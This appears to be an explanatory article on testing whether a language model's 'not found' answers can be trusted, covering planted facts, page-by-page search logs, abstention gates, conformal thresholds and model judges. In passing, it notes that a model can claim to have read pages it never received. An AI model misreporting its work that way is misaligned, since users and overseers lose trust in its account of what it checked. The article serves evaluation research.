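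A test with paired documents measures how a model handles facts the tester already knows about. It cannot show whether a particular "not found" is right, because the tester has to know where a clause is to remove it.

### Planted facts

To check whether the model can find facts in every part of a document, a user can plant some in a copy. For example, they could insert 20 invented parking-space numbers, spread evenly through a long lease, and ask about each. If the model finds those in the first 150 pages but misses most of the later ones, its "not found" is weak evidence that something is absent from the later pages.

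Finding all 20 is limited evidence that the model rarely misses such facts, because a model that misses 14% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20. To rule out a miss rate above 2% with the same confidence, the model would have to find about 150 in a row.

A model that finds a planted sentence may still miss the real answer, because planted sentences often stand out from their surroundings or share words with the question. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili filled models' contexts to the limit, accuracy on stated facts typically stayed between 30% and 60% in one set of results, while accuracy on questions that required inference often fell to near zero. A model could therefore find a planted sentence about a parking space and still miss a deposit that it has to work out from two clauses. Planted facts should resemble the real answer in wording and difficulty, and some should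 require combining passages.

### Searching page by page and keeping a log

A program can give the model one page at a time and record each result, instead of testing one search of the whole document. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes such a procedure for checking whether an agent has met an obligation. The program accepts that the record contains no sign that the agent met it only if every page has a completed negative review. A single positive review blocks that conclusion, and an incomplete or uncertain search leaves the matter unknown.

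The program, not the model, should keep the log, since a model can claim to have read pages it never received.

Splitting a document into pages should also reduce the number of missed answers. If the model misses 2% of answers in one-page texts, it will miss about 2% of the answers that fit on one page, however long the document is. The chance of at least one false hit grows with the number of pages. At a rate of 0.5% per page, it reaches 78% over 300 pages. But a false hit comes with a page number, so someone can check it quickly.

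The method fails when no single page holds the answer. If page 3 names Bob's mother and page 240 says where all her children were born, the model can correctly report that neither page gives Bob's birthplace. The conclusion that the answer is missing would then be wrong even though the log is complete. A second pass could collect every passage that mentions Bob or the people connected to him, and the model could then be asked the question about those passages together.

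### A gate outside the model

Some systems add a separate program that blocks answers with too little support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate of this kind on three older OpenAI models. It computes

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A is the agreement among three answers to the question, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the context. The gate replaces the answer with an abstention if the deficit is above 0.55.

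The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with ten questions of each kind. "Instruction" means that the prompt included an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

| | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Sources conflict, answered anyway | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Related text without the answer, answered anyway | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
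| Prompt demands an answer, answered anyway | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The gate let through seven of the ten answers to questions with conflicting sources. The model had picked one source and consistently repeated that source's answer in words from the context.

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero fabrication required both safeguards, but two of the three models achieved it with the instruction alone, and adding the gate did not change their overall results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gate cut unsupported answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question in 50.

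The gate looked more useful in a second test, with 100 questions and no documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62% of the questions when instructed to and on all of them with the gate. This is partly because C is zero without a document, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The gate also needs many extra replies, and the combined system made about 22 model calls per question.

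A gate can prevent fabrication, but it can't confirm that a "not found" answer is correct, and it may add false ones. This gate blocked none of the ten answerable questions, but ten questions are too few to rule out a rate as high as 25%, the figure for the long document above.

An abstention can also be hard to interpret because a fixed rule, rather than the model, may have produced it. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a system for checking claims in short videos, returns "insufficient" whenever it runs out of candidate evidence. Its developers turned this rule off in experiments that removed evidence, because it would have produced abstentions automatically. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also separates cases in which the model abstained from those in which a rule overrode it. A search log should record whether the model or a rule produced each abstention.

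### Conformal abstention

The gate's threshold of 0.55 comes with no promise about errors. Conformal abstention instead sets a threshold from examples with known answers, so that errors stay below a chosen rate on average. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, proposed a version that works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers that were not used to develop the system.
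2. Have the model answer each question several times. Its confidence is the number of other replies that agree with the chosen answer.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate L, the share of all n questions on which the model's confidence is high enough to answer and the answer is wrong.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition below, where α is the highest acceptable error rate.

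n/(n + 1) × L + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 examples and α = 5%, this means choosing the lowest threshold that leaves at most four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 examples, no threshold can meet a 5% target.

The guarantee is that the model has at most a 5% chance of answering a new question wrongly, averaged over possible sets of examples. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, so if it answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

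*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee about the answers the model gives. Its best method averaged 75% correct answers across six datasets. This figure is easier for a user to interpret, but the paper's proof treats the model's accuracy on the examples as its true accuracy, when it is only an estimate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a score that ranks errors well does not by itself guarantee any error rate among the selected answers.

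The first guarantee does not limit false "not founds", because a model that always abstained would satisfy it. Xu and colleagues also set minimums for how often the model answers and how often it keeps a correct answer. These limit how many correct answers the threshold blocks, but not how many the model fails to find. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical summaries, addresses missed information directly by limiting the average share of important omissions that the system fails to flag for a clinician. With a limit of 15%, it flagged 26% of the sentences in short radiology reports but 62% to 72% in three sets of longer documents, so a person can have to read most of a document to keep missed information under the limit.

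### When the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the examples used to set the threshold. More precisely, the examples and the new question must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the examples come from ten-page leases and the new question is about a 300-page lease, this condition isn't met, and more wrong answers may pass the threshold than the guarantee allows.

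For this reason, Bedi and colleagues reset their thresholds on representative local examples in each new setting. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, which removes doubtful claims from a reply, without this step. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to Qwen3 4B, accuracy could fall below the target, most noticeably in mathematics.

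Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones sharply reduced accuracy. Including enough false claims among the examples restored the target rate but left many more replies empty. A guarantee can still hold under harder conditions if the examples reflect them, though the user may get fewer answers.

Compressing a model's cache also breaks the assumption, because the compressed model behaves differently from the one the threshold was set on. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), compression removed 15.2% of Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests but worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 3%. These were safety refusals, so the numbers don't apply to "not found" answers. But they are a reason to set the threshold again after compression, even if the model seems to write as well as before.

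### Fixed rules and model judges

Every check needs a way to decide whether a reply is an abstention. One option is a fixed rule, which always gives the same reply the same score. Roig used fixed rules to mark replies about the invented leases, while Buchmann and colleagues searched for key phrases. Such rules take few resources to run, but they can miss an abstention that is worded unusually or misclassify a reply that contains both a refusal and an answer.

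A language model can handle more varied wording. The model judge in *AgentAbstain* (2026) did worse at first because it did not account for agents that refuse one step and complete the rest. After that was fixed, it disagreed with the majority of three people on 4 of 200 replies, all of which it wrongly labelled as abstentions. Even this 2% error rate could double a model's measured rate of false "not founds" if the true rate is also 2%.

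Judges can also treat "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X". The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a rule and three worked examples to prevent this. Judges also sometimes decline to judge an item. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports a test in which one judge declined a quarter of the items, while another judged them all. If the declined items cluster in a sensitive subject such as medicine, leaving them out will bias the results.

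It is probably best to use a fixed rule to identify abstentions and a language model only to judge whether answers are correct. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) does this and requires models to put their final decision in a marked box. In a manual check of 100 replies, the rule identified every abstention correctly and the language model judge made one error.

### Evidence or a learned phrase

A model can abstain at about the right rate without using the document. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models trained to abstain on questions about a robot's surroundings. The models gave the same answer to a question even when the scene changed. Simple programs given only the words of the question did as well as the trained models, so words such as "who" and "design" were enough to predict when to abstain.

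Two tests can help show whether a model's abstentions depend on the evidence. The first is to train a small program on the questions alone. If it predicts the correct abstentions as well as the model does, those abstentions do not show that the model reads the document. The second is to keep the evidence the same and change only the rest of the prompt. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a user who insisted on a claim raised one model's abstention rate by 41 points when the evidence was neutral, and that a confident earlier reply lowered another model's rate by 32 points. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a rise of 34.5 points from a change of prompt. If abstention depends mainly on evidence, the rate should change much less than this. Someone with access to the model's internal state can also check whether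 that state indicates missing information.

The Bayes calculation shows whether training has made abstentions more informative or only more frequent. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), training to abstain raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, compared with at least 78.7% before. If the answer is absent for 30% of questions and every unattempted question counts as "not found", the answer is absent for 40% of the trained model's "not found" replies. Before training, the figure was at least 42%, so training made these replies much more frequent but no more informative.

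### What to say after a partial search

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correctly choose between answering "no" and "unknown". One question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model gets a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it covers only the top 20 search results or only the main track, the answer is unknown.

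| | "No" when it should be "unknown" | "Unknown" when it should be "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, plain prompt | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, plain prompt | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% |

Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped all three models overall. But when only the type of source indicated that a list was partial, they recognized this at most 28% of the time. On real conference proceedings, Claude, when given the rule and asked to reason step by step, was right every time it had the complete index, but it replied "unknown" for only 27.8% of the partial lists.

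The search software should include a list of the pages it supplied, so that the model doesn't have to infer how much of a document it has received and can limit its reply to those pages.

| What the system did | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Read pages 1–180 of 300 | "I found no pet deposit on pages 1–180. I have not checked pages 181–300." |
| Retrieved 20 passages | "The 20 passages I received do not mention a pet deposit. Other parts of the lease may." |
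| Loaded the whole lease at once | "I could not find a pet deposit in the lease, but I may have missed it." |
| Checked every page separately | "I checked all 300 pages and found no pet deposit." |
| Found a complete list of deposits | "Clause 14 lists all the deposits, and a pet deposit is not among them." |

The last reply is the easiest to check because it cites a clause that the user can read. It relies on the lease's statement that the list is complete. But the reply covers only the file that the model received. If the landlord and tenant later signed an amendment that nobody uploaded, even a search of every page of the original lease would miss it.
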